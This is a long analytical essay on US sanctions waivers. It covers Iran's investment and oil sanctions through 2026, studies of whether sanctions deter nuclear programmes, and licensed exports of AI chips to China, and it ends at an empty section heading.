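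In September 1997 Total of France announced a $2 billion plan with Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia to develop part of South Pars, one of the world's largest gas fields. In 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright determined that the investment fell under the law and waived the penalties in the same decision.

The State Department's *Report to the Congress, Iran and Libya Sanctions Act* justified the waiver mainly by what other governments had agreed to do. The European Union had promised to work harder to keep weapons technology from Iran, and Russia had issued its first broad export controls on such technology. The EU had also made settling a separate dispute over Cuba conditional on the waivers. Penalties might have provoked retaliation against American firms and would have hit a major Malaysian company during the Asian financial crisis.

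The department also argued that penalties would not stop the project. Total had sold many of its American assets before it signed the contract, Gazprom had cancelled a $750 million credit line from the US Export-Import Bank, and Petronas had little business in the United States. The cost of the sanction (C in the earlier arithmetic) was therefore small for all three. But if Total sold its assets and Gazprom cancelled its credit line because of the law, both companies took the threat seriously.

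Later investors had less reason to take such precautions. According to the report, the State Department expected "like decisions" on waivers for EU companies in similar cases if the EU kept up its cooperation, so European companies no longer had to estimate their chances from past cases. When Royal Dutch/Shell planned its own Iranian project, the consultant Julia Nanay predicted that Washington would either waive the penalty or do nothing, according to Hart Energy's *Sanctions Against Royal Dutch/Shell's Iran Project Unlikely*. A spokesman for a business coalition against unilateral sanctions said the Total waiver had set a precedent. The United States penalised no investor under the law until 2010.

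The law may still have discouraged some companies. The State Department reported that Bakrie, an Indonesian firm, had apparently dropped out of an Iranian oilfield project partly because of American pressure, though the financial crisis was also a reason. The European and Russian promises also had some value for nonproliferation. But Total and its partners kept their contract, and Iran got its gas field developed without changing its policies.

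### What changed in 2010

Congress tightened the law in stages. In 2006 it recommended that officials decide each case within 180 days, and it raised the minimum number of penalties to three, chosen from a list of nine. In 2010 it made the deadline binding, required an investigation whenever there was "credible information" of a violation, and raised the minimum to five penalties from a list of twelve, which now included a ban on payments through American banks. A 2012 law made a company's own announcement count as credible information. Total had announced the South Pars deal in a press release, so under this rule officials would have had to start investigating at once.

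These changes raised both the chance of a determination (d) and the cost of the sanction. Congress also made waivers harder to justify. In 1998 a waiver for a company had to be "important to the national interest", but by the time of Katzman's report it had to be "essential to the national security interests of the United States".

The 2010 law also included a "special rule" that let a company avoid penalties by pledging to end its business in Iran in a way that officials could verify. The government used the rule several times. It gave some companies years to leave, because Iran repaid investors gradually and a sudden exit would have cost them a great deal. The exemption was generous, but it still required companies to leave Iran, as the law intended, whereas the 1998 waiver had let Total continue its business there.

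### Oil buyers who had to buy less

The Iran Sanctions Act did not penalise buying Iranian crude oil. Congress targeted those sales through a defence law signed on 31 December 2011. Under that law, foreign banks that did significant business with Iran's central bank, which received the payments for Iran's oil, could lose their accounts in the United States.

Applied in full, the law would have penalised banks in Japan, South Korea and other friendly countries. It therefore made an exception for the banks of any country that had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. To keep the exception, the country had to reduce its purchases again from their level in the previous 180 days. The law did not define a significant reduction, but several senators proposed an 18 per cent cut in the amount paid.

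By December 2012 the Obama administration had granted exceptions to 20 countries and territories, ten of them in the EU. Katzman's figures, in barrels a day, show how far the largest buyers' purchases fell.

| Buyer | 2011 | 2014–2016 average | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 600,000 | Negligible | Almost 100% |
| China | 550,000 | 410,000 | 25% |
| Japan | 325,000 | 190,000 | 42% |
| India | 320,000 | 190,000 | 41% |
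| South Korea | 230,000 | 130,000 | 43% |
| Turkey | 200,000 | 120,000 | 40% |
| All buyers | 2.5 million | 1.06 million | 58% |

The exceptions did not cause all of this decline. The EU imposed its own embargo in July 2012, and the loss of its purchases accounts for about two-fifths of the total fall. In January 2014 an interim nuclear agreement let the remaining customers keep their purchases steady, so most of the decline happened in about two years.

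The cuts by Japan, India, South Korea and Turkey roughly fit the senators' proposal. Three successive cuts of 18 per cent would leave a country with 55 per cent of its original purchases, and these four kept between 57 and 60 per cent. China kept 75 per cent. The comparison is loose, since the senators' proposal measured money and these figures are in barrels, but China seems to have kept its exception on easier terms than American allies did.

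Iran could also do less with the revenue from the oil it still sold. From February 2013, a buyer with an exception had to keep its payments in an account in its own country, and Iran could spend the money only on that country's goods.

### Why a condition can add pressure

An exception can strengthen the threat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would lose 60 by giving up Iranian oil completely and faces an expected penalty of 48 if it keeps buying. Under a total ban, it keeps buying. If it can instead protect its banks by cutting its purchases by a fifth, and its losses are proportional to the cut, it loses only 12, so it complies. Six months later it has to cut a fifth of what remains. It loses less than 10 by doing so, and it complies again.

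An unconditional waiver would spare a country that buys Iranian oil the same penalty as a conditional one, but it would not reduce the country's purchases. The country would also have no reason to look for other suppliers before the next renewal.

The condition also makes the threat easier to believe. Washington would hesitate to cut a large Japanese bank off from the dollar just because Japan had not stopped buying Iranian oil overnight, but it would hesitate less if Japan had refused even a modest reduction.

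Buyers can't keep cutting their purchases until they reach zero. They replace the easiest barrels first, so each cut is likely to be harder than the last. The cuts also depend on other producers having oil to sell, and the law penalized oil payments only while the president found that the world market had enough supply.

### The exceptions of 2018 and 2019

President Trump brought the oil sanctions back on 5 November 2018 and granted exceptions to eight buyers: China, India, Italy, Greece, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. Each exception lasted 180 days, and according to Katzman (2019), the buyers had to keep reducing their purchases. On 22 April 2019 the State Department announced that it would renew none of the exceptions after 2 May, so buyers lost them whether or not they had cut their purchases.

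Iran's exports had fallen from 2.45 million barrels a day in May 2018 to 1.6 million in October, before the new exceptions took effect. Japan and South Korea had stopped buying. The threat of sanctions made cautious buyers leave early, but China increased its purchases from 700,000 barrels a day to 838,000.

Ending the exceptions drove out most of the other buyers. By December 2021 the EU, Japan, India, South Korea and Taiwan were buying no Iranian oil. China was still buying about 600,000 barrels a day, and another 400,000 went to other or unknown destinations. Total exports were about 1.1 million barrels a day, almost the same as in 2014–2016, when many countries were buying legally. The 2021 figure is an estimate for a single month, under a different president, when tankers were hiding their movements. Even so, the total ban seems to have mostly shifted the trade to buyers willing to defy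 it.

Iraq received a looser waiver to buy Iranian electricity. Cyprus Mail's *Trump administration ends Iraq's waiver to buy Iranian electricity* (2025) reports that the Trump and Biden administrations repeatedly renewed it while urging Baghdad to depend less on Iranian energy. Urging a country to cut back puts less pressure on it than making its exception depend on cuts. Trump ended Iraq's waiver in March 2025.

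### Relief under the nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2018) records that the waivers took effect on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA certified that Iran had carried out the required dismantling. These waivers were a reward for verified compliance, whereas Washington had waived missile sanctions on China in return for promises.

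After the sanctions relief, Iran's oil customers quickly returned, and by May 2018 its exports had more than doubled. But Congress had not repealed the sanctions laws, so the president had to keep renewing the waivers, every 120 days for the oil sanctions. Trump renewed them for the last time on 12 January 2018. On 8 May he withdrew the United States from the agreement and announced that all the sanctions would return. His stated aim was to force Iran to negotiate a broader deal.

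Iran refused to negotiate a new agreement. It began exceeding many of the 2015 agreement's nuclear limits in mid-2019, a year after Trump withdrew from it and shortly after he ended the oil exceptions. Katzman (2019) attributes this to economic difficulties and other American pressure.

Critics of the withdrawal can argue that it damaged assurance more than any waiver had damaged the threat. In the earlier example, if the president waives sanctions half the time, the amount the target saves by complying falls from 60 to 30. It falls to 10 if the president never waives sanctions but the target sees an even chance of being punished despite complying. The drop is larger because a waiver matters only after officials have found a violation, while a complying target can be punished without any such finding.

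The gap between the harm done by the two changes narrows as detection improves, and it would disappear if officials were certain to find every violation. Inspectors were watching Iran's declared sites closely, so the arithmetic does not settle the matter for Iran. But Iran's later demands support the critics. During the 2022 talks on reviving the agreement, Iran sought a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, according to The Media Line's *Why the Biden Administration Is Restoring Iran Sanctions Waivers Now*. By then Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from bomb grade.

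Katzman found that Iran continued to develop missiles and arm its allies under the renewed sanctions. This weakens an argument that defenders of the withdrawal could make, that Washington needed the sanctions to bargain over Iran's missiles and support for armed groups because the agreement left them out. Iran stayed within the main nuclear limits for about a year after the United States left, while European governments tried and failed to preserve the economic benefits. That is hard to explain if Iran had always intended to break the agreement. Trump's withdrawal probably did more to end Iran's compliance than earlier leniency towards investors or oil buyers.

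### Waivers for civil nuclear work

Some waivers protected work that made an Iranian bomb less likely. Under the 2015 agreement, foreign companies were to help redesign the heavy-water reactor at Arak and convert the underground enrichment plant at Fordow to other uses. Ynetnews' *U.S. restores sanctions waiver to Iran with nuclear talks in final phase* reports that the waivers covered Russian, Chinese and European companies whose work made the sites harder to use for weapons. Without the waivers, those companies would have risked American sanctions for this work.

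The Trump administration therefore kept these waivers for a time after it left the agreement. In a statement quoted by Crisis Group, the State Department called them an "interim measure that preserves oversight". Argus Media's *US restores some Iran nuclear sanctions waivers* adds that they gave Washington some visibility into Iran's programme.

The administration then gradually withdrew them. It ended some in May 2019 and renewed others, at one point for 90 days instead of 180. In May 2020 it decided to end the waivers for Arak and for supplying fuel to a research reactor in Tehran, but extended the one for the Bushehr power plant, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US to End Sanctions Waivers at Iran Nuclear Sites*. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo justified the decision by pointing to Iran's nuclear advances, though those advances were also a reason to want foreign companies working on its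 reactors.

President Biden restored the waivers in February 2022. The State Department told Congress that they would help the talks and lay the groundwork for Iran's return to its commitments, according to DW. A later renewal excluded new Russian-built reactors at Bushehr because Iran was giving Russia "lethal aid" for its war in Ukraine, Crisis Group reported. The administration could withhold help with new reactors without stopping the work it wanted to continue.

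The talks did not revive the agreement, so these waivers failed as an inducement. They may still have been worth granting for the technical work.

### Licences and reversals since 2025

In February 2025, Trump ordered a return to "maximum pressure". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order directed the secretary of state to modify or rescind waivers and help drive Iran's oil exports to zero. According to WorldECR's *US to end sanctions waivers for Iranian port in action impacting India* (2025), the order also singled out the waiver for Iran's port at Chabahar, which Trump had granted in 2018 and India relied on.

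United Nations sanctions returned the same year. In August, France, Britain and Germany triggered the 2015 agreement's "snapback" mechanism, which restores the UN penalties the agreement had lifted, according to Gibson Dunn's *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*. All three had stayed in the agreement. The Trump administration had tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but the Security Council rejected its position.

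The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 20 March, Washington eased its oil sanctions by issuing a licence, valid until 19 April, that allowed anyone to buy Iranian oil already on ships. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would add about 140 million barrels to the market and hold down prices, according to The Tribune's *US Treasury eases oil sanctions on Iran till April 19* (2026). He added that Iran would have trouble accessing the money.

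Iran had done nothing to earn this licence. It had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried a fifth of the world's oil before the war, and the resulting shortage made American sanctions more expensive for Americans. A country that can raise oil prices can therefore make a waiver more likely. Indian refiners bought Iranian oil in April for the first time in nearly seven years, according to *Iran oil returns, but Indian refiners likely to hold back* in The Indian Express.

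The next licence came with conditions. On 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that halted the fighting for 60 days and required Iran to let commercial ships pass safely. Four days later the Treasury permitted the production and sale of Iranian oil until 21 August. Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) cites Bessent as saying that Iran had committed to free passage through the strait and to admitting IAEA inspectors.

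Many buyers stayed away. Sumit Ritolia, an analyst at the data firm Kpler, said Asia was unlikely to commit while American sanctions policy "continues to flip-flop", according to The Straits Times' *Iran rushes to woo Asia’s largest oil importers after US waiver*. A source at an Indian refiner told Reuters that any commitment would depend on the waiver continuing, according to Baird Maritime's *US waiver on Iran oil unlikely to draw orders from Asian refiners*. Bessent said on 30 June that Iran had been able to sell only to China because other buyers feared the consequences, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported. Refiners also had practical reasons to stay away, since most had already bought enough oil until August and payment and insurance were still difficult. But Trump had ended oil exceptions before, which made this one worth less to Iran.

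The refiners' caution proved sensible when the Treasury revoked the licence on 7 July, after Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked three tankers in the strait. CBS News' *U.S. rescinds waiver permitting Iranian oil sales after Iran attacks tankers* reports that buyers had until 17 July to finish transactions in progress and the money had to go into a blocked account. An American official called the memorandum "entirely performance-based". Iran's deputy foreign minister said the revocation itself broke the memorandum.

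This was a stronger use of a waiver than the March licence, because Iran had received the relief in return for specific commitments and lost it when it attacked ships. But the threat to withdraw the licence did not prevent the attack, perhaps because buyers had been hesitant for two weeks and Iran had little to lose.

On 24 August Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, which threatened secondary sanctions on Iran's remaining partners. He said that nobody was beyond the reach of American sanctions, but he gave governments time to change course and would not say when China, Iran's largest customer, might face penalties. "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" he asked, according to WXXI News' *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent unveils new U.S. economic sanctions to isolate Iran* (2026). A Chinese bank could reasonably conclude that its size gave it some protection even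 without a formal waiver.

The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 was due to expire at the end of 2026, but Congress passed an extension through 2031, which Trump signed on 18 September, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Signs Russia Sanctions Package, Extending US Iran Sanctions Through 2031* (2026).

On 20 November the Treasury said that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since Economic Outcast began (statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Iranian Regime Insiders Sanctioned*, 2026). That would be a steeper fall than under any earlier sanctions. But the US Navy was also blockading Iran, and a blockade stops a tanker whether or not its buyer fears American sanctions.

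## What studies of many sanctions threats find

Pakistan, India, China and Iran all went ahead despite American threats, so their histories are poor evidence about governments that the threats deterred. Statistical studies try to include those governments too, by comparing many countries or many threats. The main studies do not count waivers, but they address two related questions: whether the nonproliferation laws of the 1970s kept countries from starting nuclear programmes, and whether targets gave in less often after Washington had failed to carry out an earlier threat.

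### Countries that never started a programme

Nearly a dozen countries began work on a nuclear bomb between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so over the next three decades, according to a Brown University profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that American sanctions helped cause the decline.

Before the late 1970s the United States did not consistently punish countries for nuclear programmes. New laws then made a penalty much more likely, so a leader thinking of starting a programme had to weigh the bomb against the possible loss of American trade, aid and protection. Miller argues that the countries with most to lose held back. The governments that still tried were mainly isolated and inward-looking, and they seldom gave in once sanctioned.

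Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. He later developed the work into a book, *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), which he debates with Saunders, Coe and colleagues in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). In the book, countries depend on the United States through trade, economic and military aid, and the American troops they host. Miller finds that dependent countries became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1976, when Congress passed the first of the laws.

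To illustrate this kind of comparison with invented numbers, suppose that 10 of 50 dependent countries and 5 of 50 others start programmes before 1976, and that 1 dependent country and 4 others do so afterwards. Starts fall by nine in the first group and by one in the second. If the second group shows what would have happened anyway, the laws deterred about eight countries, though we could not tell which ones. Miller likewise infers deterrence from a pattern across many countries, without needing proof that any particular government planned a bomb and then decided against it.

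Sanctions did much worse against programmes that already existed, succeeding in only 3 of 22 cases (about 14 per cent) by Miller's count. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, attributes much of the difference to the selection effect.

The few successes mostly involved surprise. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the American laws existed, so they had not expected the penalties they later faced. Miller concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. A country used to waivers might be similarly surprised when they stop, but the 1990 cut-off did not have that effect on Pakistan.

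American presidents were waiving sanctions on Pakistan for much of the period in which Miller finds that deterrence worked. If he is right, years of leniency towards one partner did not lead other dependent countries to start their own programmes. Those countries may have thought that Pakistan was treated leniently because it bordered Afghanistan, and that they could not expect the same. Miller's statistics cannot show whether deterrence would have been stronger without the waivers.

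### What else changed in the 1970s

The reviewers largely accept that American pressure mattered, but three of them question how much of the change Miller can credit to the sanctions laws.

Fuhrmann suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, may have changed expectations even in countries that did not join, so a comparison of the years before and after 1976 could mistake the treaty's effect for the effect of the sanctions laws. Miller replies that his statistics control for whether each country had ratified the treaty, and that both ratification and dependence on the United States reduced the odds that a country would seek a bomb. He adds that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was in force but most of the sanctions laws were not. This is decent evidence that the treaty alone was not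 enough, though its effect may have grown as more countries joined.

Julia Macdonald points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from about the same time. Miller answers that export controls should have held back every country that wanted a bomb, but that since the late 1970s no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme, while several others have. American military protection might explain some of that difference, since a protected ally has less need of a bomb, but the United States also protected allies before 1976.

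Other kinds of American influence are harder to rule out. Bell (2023) also credits sanctions with deterring new programmes, but lists them alongside American leverage over other countries' civilian nuclear industries and efforts to persuade reluctant states to join the treaty. These other two influences would probably have worked best on countries that depended on Washington, so they could produce much the same pattern as the threat of sanctions.

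Jayita Sarkar objects that Miller plays down the exceptions, such as President Carter's waivers to keep nuclear fuel flowing to India after Congress tightened the law in 1978. The United States also tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme and said nothing publicly about a suspected South African nuclear test in 1979. In Sarkar's view, the United States applied the policy selectively, and the sanctions laws calmed critics in Congress but "in reality did little".

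Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but argues that American policy became much stricter. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened sanctions over nuclear weapons, and at one point it considered helping France acquire them. Later it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, both close partners, into abandoning their programmes.

That is a good answer to the claim that the laws changed nothing, but it doesn't show how other governments interpreted the exceptions. Macdonald observes that Miller tends to infer whether a target believed a threat from whether it complied. Taiwan, for example, may have believed the threat and carried on because it thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that more documents from the target governments would have improved the book. Without them, it is hard to know whether officials in Seoul or Taipei took any notice of Pakistan's waivers.

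### After Washington backs down

In *Sending a Message* (2013), Peterson studies how targets respond to American sanctions threats after the United States has failed to punish someone else. For each threat from 1971 to 2000, Peterson asks whether the target gave in, and whether the United States had recently backed down or imposed sanctions when another target resisted.

Targets were significantly less likely to give in when Washington had recently backed down, according to a summary of the study, *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*. There was weaker evidence that recently imposing sanctions made the next target more likely to give in. This doesn't establish that backing down has a larger effect than imposing sanctions, since evidence can also be weaker because there are too few cases or more variation between them.

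The main finding is also less certain because the United States does not choose its targets at random. After backing down once, a president might next threaten a more stubborn government. A war or recession could also make Washington reluctant to impose sanctions for a year or two, and the next target might resist for that reason, even if it had never heard of the earlier case.

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems because the researchers control what each person sees. Tingley and Walter had people play a game in which one player defends a position against a series of challengers. Players who had seen the defender back down were significantly more likely to challenge than those who had not. At least early in the game, defenders who faced only four challengers worked as hard to look tough as those who faced eight. This suggests that reputation can matter even when cases are rare, as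 they are with nuclear weapons. Still, laboratory players have much less at stake than a government that fears invasion, and much less information about why the defender gave way.

There is weaker evidence that sanctions influence countries other than their target. *What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009) tested the common assumption that punishing one country also warns others like it. The study identified similar countries in two ways, by region and by whether their governments were known to abuse human rights, then looked for changes in their relations with the United States after it sanctioned one of them. It found no direct evidence that the others had responded to the warning.

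Venteicher thinks the data may have missed the signal, or that other governments noticed it and did nothing. The test could also have missed successful deterrence, because a government can quietly drop a plan for a bomb without becoming friendlier to the United States. Peterson's design is better suited to the question of waivers, because every government in it had to respond to a threat made directly against it.

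### How a backdown differs from a waiver

Peterson's result does not apply automatically to waivers. By his definition, Washington backs down when it threatens a sanction, the target resists, and Washington does not follow through. A president who grants a waiver uses a power the law included from the start. He usually gives a reason and sometimes gets something in return. A target that has read the law can allow for a possible waiver, so it learns less from one than from seeing Washington abandon a threat that had looked firm.

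Some waivers come much closer to backdowns than others. Reagan's 1988 waiver for Pakistan comes close, because Pakistan kept enriching uranium and escaped the penalty. The 1996 decision not to punish China for selling ring magnets to Pakistan also looks like a backdown, although no president signed a waiver. Obama's exceptions for buyers of Iranian oil were quite different, because the buyers had to reduce their purchases to keep them.

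A researcher could also make the opposite mistake and count a response as stricter than it was. Someone who recorded only whether Washington imposed sanctions would count the 1998 sanctions on India as a firm response, although Congress soon began to relax them.

Peterson's study therefore suggests that when a target resists and a waiver lets it off with little or no penalty, the next target will probably be less inclined to give in. There is no reason to expect the same effect from a waiver that rewards a country for doing what the law required.

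A direct test would need a list of suspected violations, including those officials chose not to confirm, and a record of what similar countries did after each waiver or penalty. Secrecy makes the list hard to compile, and there have been too few nuclear cases for a precise estimate. Laws that penalise companies would be easier to study, because they produce many more cases.

### Whether a reputation carries over

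Political scientists disagree about whether a government's leniency affects what others later expect of it. Most of their evidence comes from military disputes. Jonathan Mercer, a sceptic, argues that leaders tend to attribute an adversary's retreat to circumstances rather than weakness. Daryl Press, another sceptic, studied European politics in the 1930s and American debates during the Cold War. He found that Nazi leaders and American policymakers predicted what an opponent would do from its power and how much it cared about the issue, and he found no evidence that they considered its past retreats.

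People have made similar arguments about more recent events. *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) quotes Fyodor Lukyanov, a Russian foreign policy editor, on whether Obama's decision not to bomb Syria in 2013 encouraged Vladimir Putin to invade Ukraine. Lukyanov thought it "totally clear" that the two crises had nothing to do with each other.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply in *Revisiting Reputation* that the sceptics look for the effect of reputation too late. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already judged how much their opponent cares, partly from its past behaviour, and have no need to mention that behaviour again. The effect should be easier to see earlier, when a government decides whether to start a dispute. For example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister cited Britain's retreats over Suez and Rhodesia as signs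 that Britain would not fight.

To test this, they used records of 2,332 military incidents between 1816 and 2001. They compared countries that had recently yielded without using force to those that had not, allowing for differences in power, distance, alliances and how often each country got into disputes.

| Recent record | Chance of facing a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded in the previous year | More than twice that of a country that had not yielded for ten years |
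| Yielded in the previous year, counting only challenges from countries it had not yielded to | About 60 per cent higher |
| Yielded over territory in the previous year | More than 15 times as likely to face a new challenge over territory |
| Yielded over something else | A much smaller increase in challenges over territory, and not statistically significant |
| No military victory in the previous ten years | 50 per cent higher than for a country that won in the previous year |

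These results make it hard to argue that past behaviour never matters. A country may yield because it is weak in ways the data do not capture, and others may challenge it for the same reason, so the results do not prove that yielding caused every later challenge. But the effect appears even when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compare the same pair of countries at different times, which controls for any lasting differences between pairs.

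If sanctions follow the same pattern, a waiver should most weaken threats of the same kind, so waiving a nuclear sanction would affect later nuclear cases much more than a trade dispute. The country that received the waiver would also learn more from it than countries that were only watching. The effect would outlast a change of president, because Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country's reputation survived a change of leader. They assumed that reputation loses a tenth of its original strength each year, though they also tested other rates. At that rate, Reagan's 1988 waiver for Pakistan would have counted in full in 1989 and not at all by 1999.

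Mercer's argument partly supports the use of waivers, because if other governments attribute a waiver to circumstances, they will not assume that the United States has stopped caring about nuclear weapons. Pakistani commentators reasoned roughly this way about the waivers of the 1980s. But the same reasoning could encourage a future partner to expect a waiver if Washington needs its help as badly.

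### Whether governments watch each other at all

Peterson's argument and the expected-penalty calculation both depend on the assumption that a target studies the sender and adjusts its behaviour. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested that assumption in *Talking to the Hand*, using a bargaining model and a large dataset of sanctions threats.

In the model, the sender threatens a sanction and the target decides whether to give in. If the target resists, the sender either imposes the sanction or backs down. The sender doesn't know whether the target is "tough" and would endure sanctions, or "weak" and would give in soon after they began. A weak target may therefore resist at first, hoping to pass for a tough one.

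Let B be what a weak target gains if it resists and the sender backs down, D what it loses in a short spell of sanctions before giving in, and q the chance that the sender imposes them. If giving in at once is worth zero, the weak target has no reason to resist when q is at least

B / (B + D).

If B and D are both 30, the sender must impose sanctions half the time. If D is 60, it must impose them only a third of the time. So in this model a sender can back down fairly often without losing its influence over weak targets, particularly when its sanctions are severe. Backing down also makes sense for the sender, because a target that resists a threat of severe sanctions is probably tough and would not give in anyway.

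The model leads to several predictions, including that threats succeed more often when the sanction would cost the sender little, and that senders carry out threats less often when the sanction would be very costly to the target. Morgan and Kobayashi found no support for these predictions. They conclude that senders and targets seem to give each other very little attention, at least in the ways the theory assumes.

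This makes it hard to say precisely how many waivers a threat can survive. If governments do not respond to obvious facts such as the cost of a sanction, they are unlikely to track waiver rates carefully. This does not directly contradict Peterson, because a target may notice a recent, public retreat without calculating anything more precise. Morgan and Kobayashi also accept that threats often work before the sender imposes anything.

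They suggest that researchers should pay more attention to how governments enforce sanctions law and how businesses adapt to it. Bapat and Kwon had begun to do this in 2015 with a model that includes firms as well as the sender and target governments. The sender often has to impose costs on its own companies, which have good reason to resist, as American satellite makers did over China in the 1990s. A target that knows which American companies would lose business may predict leniency better than one that only counts past waivers.

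Total's preparations before it invested in Iran and Indian refiners' caution in 2026 suggest that companies threatened with sanctions may also follow enforcement more closely than governments do. The expected-penalty model probably describes these companies' decisions better than a government's decision to build a bomb.

### When the promise fails

Pauly thinks a lack of assurance is a common reason why targets resist threats they believe. Macdonald mentions that Taiwan may have continued its nuclear work for this reason, because it feared that the United States would abandon it even if it stopped.

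Miller has come to see assurance as the more urgent problem. In a 2019 essay for CNAS, he argues that the nonproliferation laws made American threats believable, but that Washington has since undermined its promises to countries that limit their programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, yet severe sanctions stayed in place. North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years under a 1994 agreement, while the United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later an American-backed air campaign helped overthrow its leader. Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement when Trump reimposed sanctions. In a December report, CNAS (2019) also warned that broken agreements had weakened American offers of sanctions relief.

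Of these four cases, Iraq and Iran are the clearest examples of sanctions that stayed or returned despite compliance. Libya did receive sanctions relief, but other governments may have concluded from its case that a country without nuclear weapons is easier to attack, and a more reliable waiver could not remove that fear. North Korea's case is mixed because it had secretly begun to enrich uranium. Four cases are too few to establish how often assurances fail compared with threats, but they do show that stricter enforcement would not have solved every problem.

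Andrew Coe, another of the roundtable's reviewers, argues that American rewards did not persuade France or Pakistan to give up nuclear weapons because both expected to receive the rewards anyway. An unconditional waiver creates the same problem, as Pakistan's did in the 1980s. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked. But Pakistan would still have had to believe that it would lose the alliance if it continued its nuclear program.

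## AI chips for China, 2025–2026: export bans relaxed by licence

The nonproliferation laws punished acts, such as testing a bomb, whereas chip controls are based on who the buyer is. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a Chinese company cannot escape the restriction by behaving well. The aim is to keep China from training leading AI models, which takes a great many of these chips, and Chinese factories cannot make enough of them.

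A licence to export chips partly resembles a sanctions waiver, because both set aside a restriction that would otherwise apply. But a waiver forgives an act, and the buyer of a licensed chip may have done nothing wrong. A waiver can also weaken deterrence by changing what other targets expect, while a chip control works by limiting how many chips arrive. If Washington licenses half of what Chinese companies want to buy, the control still withholds the other half, regardless of what anyone in Beijing expected.

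Expectations also matter when China's government decides how much to spend on its own chip industry, because it has to guess whether American chips will stay available. Some of the rules around the chip controls are also real conditional sanctions, because they threaten to cut off supply to companies that help restricted buyers.

### Two reversals in eight months

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, designed the H20 to fall just below the limits in the export rules. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced a ban on selling the chip to China, then reversed the decision a few months later (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*).

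By then Nvidia had cancelled its Chinese customers' orders and given up production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, according to Finansavisen's *Trøbbel for Nvidia i Kina* (2025). Nvidia had built a chip to comply with the rule and lost the sales anyway. This was a failure of assurance, although it hurt an American exporter.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The administration had banned the weaker chip eight months earlier. Khawam notes that earlier governments had insisted that national security controls were not negotiable.

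### What the January rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Until then it had reviewed applications to sell these chips under a *presumption of denial*, refusing them unless the applicant showed a strong reason for an exception. It now reviews them case by case, with no default answer.

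The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips that have a *total processing performance* (TPP), the bureau's measure of computing power, below 21,000 and that exchange data with their memory below a set speed. It also lists what an exporter must certify or provide. The company certifies facts to the bureau, whereas under the nonproliferation laws the president certified facts to Congress.

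| Subject | What the exporter must certify or provide |
|---|---|
| Volume | Evidence that China and Macau will receive no more than 50 per cent of the computing power that American users have received from the same product |
| American supply | Data showing that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users |
| Military use | Confirmation that no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely |
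| Remote customers | The buyer's screening procedures, and a list of its remote users linked to China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Testing | Confirmation that an independent American laboratory will check the specifications of every shipment, which it may do by testing a sample |

The volume cap is based on all American sales since the product's launch, so if Nvidia has sold 1.8 million H200s to American users, it can send China up to 900,000. Khawam reports an estimate of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. This is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, and enough to train models as good as the best American ones of early 2026. The cap rises as American sales grow, regardless of how many chips China already has.

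Trump imposed the 25 per cent charge separately from the rule, in a proclamation of 14 January that put a tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States (Mondaq, 2026). Chips for American data centres, research and several other domestic uses are exempt. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because the bureau relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States. A chip sent straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so an H200 for a Chinese customer has to enter the United States first, where the laboratory tests it and the importer pays the tariff. Critics have questioned whether the charge is legal.

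The H200 rule puts obligations on Nvidia and its customers but does not require the Chinese government to change any policy. By contrast, a country could keep its 2012 exception for buying Iranian oil only by buying less. Washington obtained revenue this time, but not a pledge from Beijing like the one it obtained when it waived missile sanctions in the 1990s.

### What reached China

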